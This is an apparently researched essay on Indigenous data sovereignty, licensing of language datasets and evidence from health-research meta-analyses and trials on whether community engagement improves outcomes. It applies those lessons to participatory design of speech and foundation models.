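First Nations in Canada began developing the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, while setting up their own health survey. Under OCAP, a community collectively owns information about itself, controls research at every stage, and can see data about its members no matter who holds it. Possession, which means physically holding the data, is probably the most useful of the four principles, because a community that has the only copy can stop a new use without winning a lawsuit.

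Access to data can also have quick practical benefits. Kukutai describes how Māori tribes could see vaccination rates during the COVID-19 pandemic on a data platform run for them, and used them to choose which neighbourhoods to visit.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles respond to an earlier set, called FAIR, for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A team could publish a tribe's recordings without asking the tribe and still follow FAIR perfectly. CARE gives the tribe grounds to object but no way to enforce its objection.

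The San, Indigenous peoples of southern Africa whom scientists have studied for generations, issued their Code of Research Ethics in 2017. San leaders had been angry about a 2010 genome study because the researchers got consent from individual San men but didn't consult San organisations. The code asks for respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and proper process. Researchers must take their proposals to the San Council first. If they break the code, the San can refuse to work with their institution again and, in extreme cases, publish the researchers' names. These penalties are much less of a threat to a company that already has its recordings than to an anthropologist who hopes to return.

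Tribal review boards in the United States have more legal power because tribes are governments. The Navajo Nation's board can reject a study and reviews papers before publication. The Nation has also had a moratorium on genetic research since 2002. A board like this could have stopped the schizophrenia study before it began. But a board could also suppress findings that embarrass tribal leaders, so researchers and tribes should agree in advance on valid grounds for objecting to a paper. These should include correcting an error or protecting a sacred story, but not hiding a leader's misconduct.

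A benefit-sharing agreement gives a community part of what others earn from its knowledge. A South African research council patented an appetite suppressant from hoodia, a plant the San had long chewed on hunting trips. In 2003 it agreed to give them 6 per cent of its royalties and 8 per cent of the payments it received as development progressed. The companies developing the product later abandoned it, so the San received little. In 2019 the rooibos tea industry agreed to pay San and Khoi groups 1.5 per cent of the price farmers receive for the crop. This agreement was much less risky because rooibos was already selling.

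A royalty would be hard to apply to a model trained on many languages. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that the 680,000 hours of web audio used to train OpenAI's Whisper included 1,381 hours of Māori. If a company with the same mix set aside 6 per cent of its sales for speakers and divided the money among languages by hours of audio, Māori speakers would receive about $122 per million dollars of sales. A fixed payment before training would be simpler and probably larger.

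### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku, the Māori media company that refused to sell its recordings, began in 1990 as a radio station and belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand. By 2017, according to its own account in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022), it had digitised thousands of hours of audio, much of it from elders who had grown up speaking Māori, but transcribing the recordings by hand was slow. In 2018 it won government funding to teach computers Māori and asked the public to read sentences aloud. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku attributes its success in gathering recordings to the trust it had built as a tribal broadcaster, which an outside company could not have gained by spending more on advertising.

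Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship, and requires any benefit from the data to return to the people it came from. Te Hiku decides on requests for the data according to Māori custom rather than releasing it openly. Outsiders can use some of its tools after signing a binding agreement. Prohibited uses include surveillance and building Māori datasets. Without the ban on building datasets, a company could run its own recordings through Te Hiku's speech recogniser and train a competing one on the transcripts.

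OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023), Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, who work on Te Hiku's language technology, objected that a foreign company had made a product from Māori speech without asking any Māori body. The programmer Willison (2023) quoted their main questions on his blog: where OpenAI had got the Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build something from the data and release it to everyone. OpenAI had not described its sources in enough detail to answer them. Markl and her co-authors think the recordings were probably not the ones Te Hiku had collected and tried to protect, but the objection does not depend on Te Hiku's recordings having been used.

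Since then, companies' models have become much better at Māori. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity now answer fluently in the standard Māori taught in schools, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Te Hiku's speech recogniser is 92 per cent accurate on Māori and 82 per cent on speech that mixes Māori and English. Te Hiku's refusal did not keep the language out of companies' models, but it may still give Māori some bargaining power, because those models seem to have learned the standard language from web text better than the dialects.

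In a newer project, Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from less than eight hours of recordings of one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell the synthetic voice from human speech, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Google paid for part of the work and asked for no share in the result, which let the team pay Katipa.

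Who owns the voice is less clear. Keegan told IEEE Spectrum that it belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but to the collective from a Māori point of view, because her ancestors handed the language down to her. He has not published the model, and in May 2026 he was discussing its guardianship with the three tribes she belongs to. These talks are a good precedent, but settling the question before recording would have been safer, in case Katipa and the tribes disagreed.

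Māori objections have continued. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026, the technologist Amber Craig argued that Māori data should stay in Māori hands and not go to companies that "don't care about us". But holding data locally costs money. RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, says that the government funded Te Hiku's main language project for seven years from 2020, so that grant is nearly over. A Wellington company donated the computing for Keegan's voice for one year. When a donation like that ends, a tribe that cannot pay for a server may have to accept a large company's terms.

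### Other ways to keep control

Few communities have a radio station with its own engineers. The alternatives divide control and income in different ways:

| Arrangement | Who controls the data | What outsiders must do | What speakers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nwulite Obodo licence, from legal researchers at the University of Pretoria and their partners | Whoever publishes the dataset | Users in Africa and other developing countries can use it freely, while those in rich countries must share benefits | A share of the benefits, if the publisher passes it on |
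| Esethu licence, from the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners | Whoever publishes the dataset | African users can use it freely, while foreign companies pay for commercial use | Money for collecting more data in their language |
| Howard University and Google's collection of African American English | Howard | Google may use it in its products, while others need Howard's permission | Payment for recording, and perhaps products that understand them |
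| Karya, an Indian non-profit organisation that sells language data | Mostly the buyer | Pay for the data | Wages, and a further payment when Karya resells their work |

The two African licences respond to an old complaint about open datasets, that volunteers such as Masakhane's members could spend months building one and a rich company could then download it for free. The Esethu licence dates from 2025, and its creators first applied it to a collection of isiXhosa speech. Its reinvestment rule is attractive because a single sale could pay for many more recordings. But the rule works only if foreign companies want the data enough to pay, and many may choose a free dataset instead.

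Using location to decide who pays also produces odd results. A wealthy bank in Johannesburg might get the data free, while a Nigerian student starting a small business in London has to negotiate. A licence could base payment on a company's income instead, although a large company could then get the data through a small subsidiary.

Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, released its collection in 2025 after recording about 600 hours of speech in 32 states. It planned to share the data with other historically Black colleges and universities first. Howard has lawyers, servers and a reputation to protect, so it can negotiate with Google far better than an informal group. But speakers of African American English do not elect Howard's governing board, and a speaker in rural Mississippi may have no connection with the university. For much the same reason, Keegan wants the tribes,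 rather than his university, to hold his dialect's voice. University ownership would be easier to defend if an elected panel of speakers could veto new licences.

Paying speakers is the simplest arrangement, and they should be paid under all the others too, but payment alone gives them no control over the data. Payments on resale, like Karya's, at least let speakers earn more if the data proves more valuable than expected.

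Communities can also attach conditions without a contract. Kukutai describes digital labels that Indigenous groups add to material in museums and databases. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in north-eastern North America, have labelled wax-cylinder recordings of their people made in 1890 and now held in the Library of Congress. Some labels for biological data show that a community is open to collaboration or to commercial use. The labels are not legally binding, but careful researchers can learn from them whom to ask, information that old archives often lack.

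### The case for open data

Restrictions have drawbacks, and Māori projects show some of the benefits of openness. Te Hiku built its recogniser on free software that others had published. Keegan and Eng also used free software, including a program for turning spelling into sounds that already contained draft rules for pronouncing Māori, so they could improve those rules instead of starting again. Open data also lets outsiders check results, whereas nobody can recalculate Te Hiku's 92 per cent figure on the same recordings without Te Hiku's permission.

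Requiring outsiders to negotiate for data may leave a language unsupported if its community has no engineers of its own. For example, a village council might hold 50 hours of speech and require every user to negotiate. A large company may decide that 10,000 potential customers are not worth a lawyer's time, and students will choose an easier language. The council would then have protected its members from exploitation, but they would have no speech recogniser. Te Hiku recognises a related danger, that communities worried about misuse sometimes withhold knowledge from their own people, so it does not reach the next generation.

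Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, replies that privileged groups may benefit more than others from openly shared resources. He compares putting Indigenous speech into Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recordings, to taking artefacts for museums. Anyone may download a dataset, but a company with thousands of processors can do far more with it than a tribe with two laptops. This is a good argument against requiring a community to publish its data, but a weaker one against letting it choose to, since some speakers may want speech recognition in their language on every phone and may not mind who profits.

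The most practical objection is that licences are hard to enforce. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Once someone has copied a file, its owners may never find out that a company trained a model on it, and if they do, they may not be able to afford a lawsuit. Licences may therefore keep out universities that comply with them without stopping companies from using the data.

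This is a reason for communities to rely less on the licence and more on keeping the data themselves. A community can keep the recordings on its own server and let approved researchers run their programs there, so that only the results leave. It can also publish one hour of a 50-hour speech collection for testing and keep the rest private. Neither method would have stopped OpenAI from collecting Māori audio that was already on the web, but both protect unreleased recordings. A community can also set a date, perhaps five years ahead, to review its restrictions. If no one has built anything useful by then, it can open the data.

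## Whether engagement improves results

Advisory boards, long visits and community-run servers cost money, so a funder may reasonably ask what they achieve. Supporters of engagement claim that researchers owe it to people, that it makes research run better (for instance, by persuading more people to join), and that it improves outcomes such as people's health. Trials can test the last two claims because they are about cause and effect, but no trial can test whether researchers owe people engagement. Surgeons, for example, ask for consent because patients have a right to decide what happens to their bodies, and they would have to keep asking even if a trial showed that consent did nothing for recovery.

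Harris, Cook and colleagues (2018), in *Searching for the Impact of Participation in Health and Health Research*, distinguish participation as a means of making a project work from participation as an end, in which a group gains control over its own development. They object to reviews that judge participation by health outcomes alone, because a partnership may change a local organisation or a government policy years after the study finishes, and journals often publish the health results separately from the story of the partnership. The objection is fair, but researchers should still say beforehand what they expect to change and by when. Otherwise any later benefit could count in favour of engagement, and no result could count against it.

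### What 131 controlled studies found

*The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups* (O’Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) combined 131 studies of programmes that community members helped choose, design or deliver. The programmes covered topics such as smoking, diet and breastfeeding. Every study had a comparison group, but only 59 assigned people or places at random. Of the 131 studies, 113 took place in the United States.

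Because the studies measured different things, the reviewers converted each result into an effect size, *d*:

d = (average in the engaged group − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people in the comparison group eat an average of three portions of fruit and vegetables a day, with a standard deviation (the typical difference between people) of 1.5 portions. An effect of 0.33 would mean that people in the engaged programme eat about half a portion more a day.

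The average effect on health behaviours was 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.40). The effect on health consequences, such as weight or cholesterol, was smaller, at 0.16 (0.06 to 0.27), as one would expect if people change their habits first and their bodies respond slowly and only in part. Effects on people's confidence that they could change and on the support they felt from others were both a little over 0.4, but far fewer studies measured them.

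These averages are modest but useful, because a small change in many people's habits can prevent a lot of illness. They are a poor guide to any single programme, though. The studies' results varied so much that a new programme's effect on behaviour could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3, which would be harmful, to 0.9. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers mainly publish the small studies that find a benefit.

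It is also unclear how long the benefits last. Twenty studies measured behaviour again some time after the programme. Their average effect was 0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.34, so the original benefit might have lasted in full or disappeared. Effects tended to be larger in studies with a follow-up of more than a year than in those with a shorter one. This may be because some benefits take time to appear, or because researchers plan a long follow-up mainly when they expect a lasting effect.

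### Which kind of engagement worked best

O’Mara-Eves and colleagues also grouped the programmes by what community members did. These are the effects on health behaviour:

| What community members did | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Average number of participants per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the problem and organised themselves | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.48 | 1,067 |
| Collaborated on the design | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.51 | 1,925 |
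| Gave their views on the design | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 849 |
| Delivered the programme | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 310 |

Programmes delivered by ordinary community members had the largest effect, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the reviewers' recommendation of this approach as "particularly effective" is stronger than their evidence allows. These programmes were also smaller and often one-to-one, so participants may have benefited from the extra attention.

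People who deliver a programme may have no say in what it contains. A mother who teaches her neighbours about breastfeeding from a hospital's script would count as delivering the programme, but she might rank near the bottom of Arnstein's ladder. The results therefore don't support the idea that giving people more power produces better health, but the differences are too uncertain to refute it.

Most of the studies could not isolate the effect of engagement, because they compared a programme that included it with ordinary care, a different programme or no programme. If a breastfeeding class run by local mothers does better than no class, the class may have helped regardless of who taught it. Only 13 of the 131 studies directly compared groups that were the same except for the presence of community members. In one of these, peers and non-peers taught the same healthy-eating programme from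 the same materials.

The average effect in the 13 direct comparisons was 0.34, almost identical to the 0.33 in the other studies. This is encouraging because it suggests that involving community members adds something of its own, but it is also a little odd. If their involvement alone adds 0.34, a programme that involves them should beat no programme by more than that, unless the programme itself has no effect. The 13 studies probably differed from the rest in other ways. They are also too few to settle the matter, and replacing a professional with a peer tests the effect of who delivers a programme better than the effect of who controls it.

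### Women's groups and newborn deaths

Trials of women's groups in poor countries provide some of the best evidence that participation can save lives. A trained local woman leads each group through a series of meetings, often monthly. The members decide which problems in pregnancy and childbirth matter most, then plan solutions, carry them out and assess how they went. The method draws on Freire's popular education. In Malawi, groups set up bicycle ambulances, distributed mosquito nets and started shared funds.

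*Women's groups practising participatory learning and action* (Prost, Colbourn and colleagues, 2013) combined seven randomised trials from Bangladesh, India, Malawi and Nepal, covering 119,428 births. The researchers randomly assigned whole areas and counted deaths among all births there, whether or not the mother had attended a group. The odds of a newborn dying were 20 per cent lower in areas with groups (odds ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.67 to 0.96). For mothers' deaths, which are much rarer, the odds ratio was 0.77, but the confidence interval was 0.48 to 1.23, so the groups might have made no difference.

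An earlier version of the analysis reported a clear 37 per cent fall in mothers' deaths. According to the 2014 correction notice for *Women's groups practising participatory learning and action*, the analysts should have combined the logarithms of the odds ratios, not the odds ratios. This mistake tends to give too much weight to the most favourable trials, so people who quote the old figure are claiming more than the trials showed.

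The results varied a great deal from place to place. Seward, Neuman and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of women’s groups practising participatory learning and action*, list the effects on newborn deaths in six of the seven trials, and Pulkki-Brännström, Haghparast-Bidgoli and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory learning and action cycles with women’s groups to prevent neonatal death*, report how many pregnant women attended at least one meeting. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths in areas with groups:

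| Trial | Pregnant women who attended | Ratio for newborn deaths (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rural Nepal, 2001–2003 | 37% | 0.70 (0.53 to 0.94) |
| Rural eastern India, 2005–2008 | 37% | 0.68 (0.59 to 0.78) |
| Rural Bangladesh, 2005–2007 | 3% | 0.92 (0.75 to 1.12) |
| Mumbai slums, 2006–2009 | Under 30% | 1.48 (1.06 to 2.08) |
| Rural Malawi, 2005–2009 | 51% | 0.59 (0.40 to 0.86) |
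| Rural Bangladesh, 2009–2011 | 36% | 0.62 (0.43 to 0.89) |

In the four trials where at least 30 per cent of pregnant women joined the groups, newborn deaths fell by 33 per cent and mothers' deaths by 49 per cent. The researchers had proposed that threshold before combining the trials, but they based it partly on what had happened in one of them. Women also chose whether to attend, so villages where many joined may have differed in other ways, such as having better group leaders.

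The two trials in Bangladesh make the link with attendance more convincing, because they took place in the same districts. The first had 162 groups, reached very few pregnant women and found no clear effect. The researchers then tried again with 810 groups, and newborn deaths fell by more than a third.

Mothers who did not attend the groups seem to have benefited too. In the first Indian trial, 37 per cent of pregnant women attended, and newborn deaths in the whole area fell by about 32 per cent. If only attenders' babies had benefited, deaths among them would have had to fall by about 86 per cent, which is hard to believe. More likely, members passed on what they had learned or changed things for everyone.

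Seward and colleagues found that the odds of using a clean delivery kit at a home birth were almost three times as high in areas with groups. Birth attendants there were also more likely to wash their hands and to cut the cord with a sterile blade. But women were no more likely to give birth in a clinic, attend the recommended check-ups or start breastfeeding within an hour. The groups mainly changed practices that people could adopt at home without waiting for a health service to improve.

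In Mumbai, more newborns died in the areas with discussion groups. The groups seem unlikely to have caused this, but it would be unfair to credit them with the good results and dismiss the bad one as chance. The method may work better in villages where most women give birth at home than in a city.

The trials also don't show how much of the benefit came from participation. The comparison areas had no women's groups, so lectures on clean cord-cutting might have done as well. *Community interventions with women’s groups to improve women’s and children’s health*, a review of Indian programmes, describes two trials that mainly tried to persuade families to adopt particular practices. One, with frequent meetings and home visits, cut newborn deaths by more than half. The other used a less intensive version across seven districts and had no effect on newborn deaths. Participatory groups reduced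 newborn deaths by around 30 per cent in each of the three Indian studies the review describes, and by more among marginalised families. Persuasion can therefore work too, though participation may work more reliably in rural India.

The groups cost an average of $203 per birth in the area (range $61 to $537), in 2016 prices adjusted for purchasing power. Pulkki-Brännström and colleagues still judged them good value in all four countries. *Women's Groups to Improve Maternal and Child Health Outcomes* (2015), an editorial, warned that trials with generous staffing can show that a method worked in one place, but not that an ordinary health ministry could repeat it. That worry has since partly eased, because one of the successful Indian programmes used the government's own community health workers. According to *Economic evaluation of participatory women's groups*, the state of Jharkhand later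 introduced groups in 21 of its 24 districts.

### Whether more people join trials

Most clinical trials struggle to find enough participants, so enrolment is a natural test of whether engagement makes research run better. Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018, *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*) found seven randomised studies that compared enrolment with and without patient or public involvement. Involvement raised the odds of enrolling by 16 per cent (interval 1 to 34 per cent). If 100 of 1,000 invited people would normally join, involvement would add about 14 more, and perhaps as few as one or as many as 30.

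In these seven studies, patients or members of the public had mostly helped to write or present the information that people received before deciding whether to join a trial. Crocker and colleagues found no study of how enrolment changed when patients helped to choose the question or design the trial. The 16 per cent figure is therefore an estimate of the effect of better leaflets and videos. Patients who helped to design a trial might make a larger difference, for example by telling researchers that it required too many hospital visits.

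When Crocker and colleagues added 12 studies without randomisation, the increase in the odds of enrolling grew to 87 per cent, but the results varied so much that the next project might see enrolment fall. Two of the studies involved churches. In Arizona, Catholic church partners designed and helped to run recruitment for a diabetes-prevention trial among Mexican Americans, and the odds of enrolling were more than 13 times as high as with the researchers' own methods. In Michigan, churches tried to recruit African Americans with diabetes, and the odds were 59 per cent lower than when the health system invited them. The Michigan researchers suggested that people did not want their congregation to know about their illness. A speech project on a stigmatised condition could have the same problem if it asked a pastor to find speakers.

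Involvement seemed to improve enrolment mainly when it included someone who had lived with the condition. The odds of enrolling were about three times as high in those studies and hardly changed in the others. Crocker and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, because the studies differed in many other ways and most were not randomised. They could not conclude whether involvement keeps people in a trial after they join.

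Telling people about engagement is not enough to attract them. *The impact of advertising patient and public involvement on trial recruitment* (Hughes-Morley, Hann and colleagues, 2016) tested a colourful leaflet about the patients and carers who had helped to design a mental health trial. Patients and carers had also designed the leaflet. The researchers randomly assigned 34 mental health teams to send their patients the usual invitation with or without it. The teams invited 8,182 people. Of those sent the leaflet, 4 per cent joined the trial, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that mentions its community panel on a consent form should not expect many more people to sign.

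Engagement can make recruitment cheaper or more expensive. In one study, recruiting through local contacts at community centres cost $23 per recruit, compared with $11 for the alternative. In another, asking women already in a health study to recruit their husbands cost $59 per recruit, compared with $259 for mass mailing.

### Vaccination and the amount of engagement

Xie, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Community Engagement in Vaccination Promotion*, combined 20 studies and found that vaccination rates rose by 34 percentage points after programmes with community engagement. But 12 of the studies had no comparison group, so some of the rise might have happened anyway, for instance because of a national campaign. The difference between people in the programmes and people outside them was 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 29.

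Even this figure combines very different results. The reviewers report an I² of 98.4 per cent, which is the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. An average of 18 points could come from some programmes achieving 35 points and others achieving nothing. A health department would learn more from the study closest to its own situation than from the average.

Xie and colleagues also report larger gains in studies with more engagement: 49 points for high engagement, 45 for moderate and 15 for low. They measured engagement by counting how many of four tasks the community partners had helped with: recruiting participants, developing the programme, running it and collecting data. Partners who did all four under a university's orders would therefore score higher than partners who had full control of two. Only three studies reached the high level, and none of them was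 a randomised trial.

Other reviews do not find this pattern. *Community-led strategies for communicable disease prevention and management*, a 2025 review of programmes in low- and middle-income countries, found no visible relationship between the level of participation and results. One of its trials measured 60 outcomes, of which 27 improved, one got worse and 32 did not change. Crocker and colleagues also found no significant difference between one-off advice and full membership of the research team.

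There is fairly good evidence that engagement can help, but very little that shared control helps more than a modest role for the community. Communities may still be entitled to shared control, but a team that wants to justify it by its results needs better evidence. New trials are arriving slowly. *Community engagement* (Swider, Edwards and Bejster, 2026) introduces a journal collection on models of engagement and their effectiveness, and only one of the collection's 28 papers was a clinical trial.

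### What exists for AI

AI developers have often worked with communities, but a project's success does not show that the community's involvement caused it. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists several health examples. The FAITH! project used community-based methods with African Americans to develop a heart-screening tool, which scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but measuring the community's contribution would require a comparison with a tool built for the same people without their involvement. In another example, a randomised trial found that Wysa, a chatbot developed with attention to its users, reduced depression and anxiety in people with long-term illnesses, but the trial did not test whether the way Wysa was developed contributed to this result.

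One chatbot experiment comes closer to the comparison needed. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Researchers trained one model on the resulting rules and another on rules the company had written. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the other model on a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics.

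This is evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. But there was only one model of each kind, so the improvement may have come from a few well-worded rules, regardless of who proposed them. The participants were also a sample of the general public, not the people biased answers harm most, and they had no say in whether to build the chatbot.

### The PiPrO simulation

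PiPrO, the method that Templin and colleagues propose, is meant to let an AI system take account of disagreements between patients and doctors. For a given case, such as whether someone will keep taking a medicine, it produces one score from a description meant for the community and another from a description meant for doctors. It then combines them:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × doctors' score

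The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0.8, for example, the community's side counts four times as much as the doctors'. The system adjusts α during training according to how well its predictions agree with feedback from both groups. A hospital could see from the final value whose views had more influence, which is harder when a system averages everyone's answers.

Templin and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 artificial cases with simulated feedback. The simulated community commented on every case but sometimes gave the wrong answer at random. The simulated doctors commented on only some cases and were biased towards predicting that patients would take their medicine. α moved towards the doctors when the researchers made the community's answers more random, and towards the community when they made the doctors more biased.

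The simulation therefore shows that the method can respond sensibly to unreliable feedback, at least when the feedback is unreliable in the ways the simulation's designers chose. Predictions were most accurate when the two sides had roughly equal weight, with α between about 0.4 and 0.6. But when only one side's feedback was poor, the system often moved α close to 0 or 1, because it had learned to agree with the feedback even when this made its predictions less accurate. Developers who train a real system on people's approval could have the same problem.

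No patient, doctor or community member gave any of the feedback, so the simulation cannot show that community input improves health care. Real patients may disagree with a doctor because they know that a medicine makes them too drowsy to drive to work. A simulation that treats their disagreement as random error leaves out the main reason for asking them. The method also lets patients influence a number, but not what the system predicts or whether a clinic should use it.

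Templin and colleagues acknowledge that they need real data, and suggest testing PiPrO in clinics with random assignment or a stepped-wedge design. In a stepped-wedge trial, all clinics start without the system and switch to it in random order, so the clinics still waiting serve as the comparison. Such a trial would show whether PiPrO helps patients, but to find out whether the community's part in it helps, some clinics would need a version trained on doctors' feedback alone.

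### A controlled test for a language tool

Recruitment is the cheapest place to start testing whether engagement helps. A team collecting speech online could send a random half of its invitations in the engineers' wording and the other half in wording that speakers of the dialect had revised. If 10 per cent of people normally accept, the team would need about 15,000 invitations to have a good chance of detecting a gain as large as the average in Crocker and colleagues' randomised studies. A big recording drive could send that many, and the test would add little to its costs beyond paying the speakers who revised the wording.

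It is harder to test whether engagement produces a better tool. Suppose researchers gave half of a region's clinics a speech recogniser built with patients and the other half one built without them. They would learn which recogniser was better, but the difference might be due to the skill of the engineers. They would need many recognisers of each kind, all built by the same engineers. This is now practical because a team can adapt one foundation model to each town with a modest amount of local speech.

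A trial might take 36 towns with different dialects, sort them into 12 sets of three similar towns and draw lots within each set. Each town would have $15,000 for local work, of which it would spend $6,000 in one of these ways:

| Arm | Who decides what to record, how to transcribe it and which errors matter most | What the $6,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer-led | The engineers | About 60 more hours of transcribed speech |
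| Local delivery | The engineers | A local speaker who shows patients how the recogniser works |
| Shared decisions | The engineers and a panel of ten patients and nurses, jointly | Eight paid panel meetings, with travel and interpreting |

The engineer-led towns get the same money because a company that skips the meetings could spend the savings on more data. If the panels do not improve accuracy more than 60 extra hours of speech do, the company has a case, on accuracy alone, for buying the speech. Local delivery has its own arm because it had the largest estimated effect in O'Mara-Eves and colleagues' review, and because a separate arm could help show whether better results require people to share decisions or only to help introduce the tool.

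The main outcome would be the share of consultations whose written record contains an error that could change a patient's care, such as a missing "no" or a wrong dose. Doctors and dialect speakers from outside the 36 towns should define these errors before the trial starts, because a measure chosen by the engineers or the panels could favour their own systems. With the patients' permission, bilingual listeners would then check 200 consultations in each town without knowing which arm the town was in. The researchers should also report the word error rate, how many patients agreed to use the recogniser, and whether each clinic was still using it a year later.

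If 20 per cent of records in the engineer-led towns had a serious error and similar towns otherwise differed by only a few percentage points, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a fall to 15 per cent. It would probably miss a fall to 18 per cent, so finding no significant difference would not prove that the panels were useless.

On these assumptions, the local work would cost $540,000. Checking 7,200 consultations at $15 each would add $108,000, and engineers, computing and an independent evaluation team might cost another $400,000. That gives a rough estimate of $1.05 million in total, similar to what the cheaper women's group programmes cost.

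The researchers should record every decision that a panel changed, because if the panels approved whatever the engineers suggested, the trial would have tested only the effect of holding meetings. A panel must also be able to refuse a recogniser for its town. The researchers should then keep that town in the comparison, using the clinic's usual notes if patients agree to have them checked. If they dropped every town that refused, they would be comparing all of the engineers' towns with only those towns whose panels had liked the idea.

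## What carries over to language technology and what does not

Until somebody runs such a trial, the case for copying health researchers' methods depends largely on an analogy:

1. Health research and language technology both affect groups that have little power over them.
2. Engaging those groups helped in health research.
3. The conditions that made engagement help already exist in language technology, or people can create them.
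4. Engagement will therefore probably help in language technology too.

Both fields affect people with little power over them. The sex workers in Cambodia could not change the tenofovir protocol, and no Māori body gave OpenAI permission to train Whisper on Māori speech. The harms differ because a trial can physically injure people, while a speech recogniser usually wastes their time or shuts them out of a service. Losing access to a service can also be serious. Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues (2024), in *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society*, report on a workshop for 53 computing researchers, advocates and members of affected communities. One participant described a deaf woman who could get updates about her place on a kidney transplant list only by telephone.

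The health evidence supports only a modest version of the claim that engagement helped, since nobody has shown that sharing control with communities works better than giving them a smaller role. The analogy with health research therefore can't show that giving speakers a veto improves products, although speakers may be entitled to one anyway.

Most of the doubt is about whether the conditions under which engagement worked in health research carry over. Health researchers could usually find and meet the people concerned. They could still change parts of the study, a funder or an ethics committee often wanted them to engage, and people had time to get to know each other. Language technology projects often lack several of these conditions.

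### A trial has a site, but a foundation model does not

A health trial has a location, an end date and a list of participants. Nurses, poets and teenagers in 100 countries may be using a foundation model within a day of its release. Its makers can't list all its uses, let alone everyone it will affect.

Trial results, like language models, are used far beyond the communities that took part in the research, so the two fields differ less here than they seem to. Women in South Africa and Uganda tested lenacapavir for HIV prevention, but people all over the world may take it, and nobody consulted most of them. Regulators and doctors can protect those later patients because a drug has a stated use. They know which disease it should prevent and roughly who will take it. A general-purpose model doesn't come with such a definite claim for anyone to check later.

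*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reviews how the public has influenced foundation models. Most commonly, workers compare two answers from a model, and the developers train it to give more of the kind the workers prefer. Developers have also asked the public to propose and vote on rules, as Anthropic did, and have invited outside experts to try to make a model misbehave. In nearly every case, the developers decided what to do with the input they received.

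Suresh and colleagues call this limit a "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. First, companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. Second, participation works best when people can draw on what they know about their own circumstances, but the makers of a universal model have to leave those circumstances out. A teacher may struggle to say whether a model should put "being respectful" above "conveying clear intentions", but she would have far more to say about a tutoring program in her own classroom.

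Governments could change the problem of control by changing the law. The problem of universality would remain even if a charity owned the model, although it may have become less severe. Current models follow long written instructions, so speakers of each dialect could write their own page on how a model should spell their words, without needing the company to retrain it. But the company would still decide which instructions the model may follow.

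Suresh and colleagues propose three layers, named after the parts of a floor, instead of asking everyone to steer one model. The "foundation" is the general model. The "subfloor" sits on top of it and serves one field, such as clinical care. Non-profit organisations, local governments or unions would own this layer. The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place.

They apply this to software that transcribes medical consultations. An organisation in a mostly Black community collects African American speech and asks Black midwives which errors could endanger mothers. An organisation of Asian immigrants collects other accents and asks about errors related to mental health. The two organisations pool their recordings, adapt one speech recogniser and test it for both sets of errors. Each hospital then discusses with its own patients whether to use the recogniser, and may decide against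 it. No clinic has to collect enough speech on its own, and patients have a specific product to discuss.

This is a good plan because it puts engagement where the comparison with health research is closest. But the example is hypothetical, and the pool could reproduce the problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it holds 900 hours of one dialect and 20 hours of another. Engineers who minimise the average error will mostly improve the recogniser for the larger group, so the members need a rule that the recogniser must meet a minimum standard for every dialect before release. Suresh and colleagues add that a pool for all of English could become as remote as a company. It is also unclear whether the company, the pool or the hospital would be responsible if the recogniser dropped a "no".

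Another way to deal with scale is to consult a cross-section of the public. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, describes forums by Meta and Stanford University in which thousands of participants from around the world considered questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young prefers to start with the people a system is most likely to harm, because other people's concerns may outweigh theirs in a general sample. This seems right for language technology, since if 1 per cent of a country speaks a dialect, a representative panel of 100 people will contain about one speaker.

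Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, are more hopeful about scale itself. They identify three differences between commercial AI and participatory methods. Companies develop AI centrally, while participatory work happens in many places. Companies define their publics by calculation, while participatory projects work with groups that define themselves. Companies tend to want public input for its usefulness, while the participatory tradition also values it for its own sake. They argue that these differences are not inevitable, because commercial AI grew through investment in its infrastructure, and participation would need infrastructure of its own.

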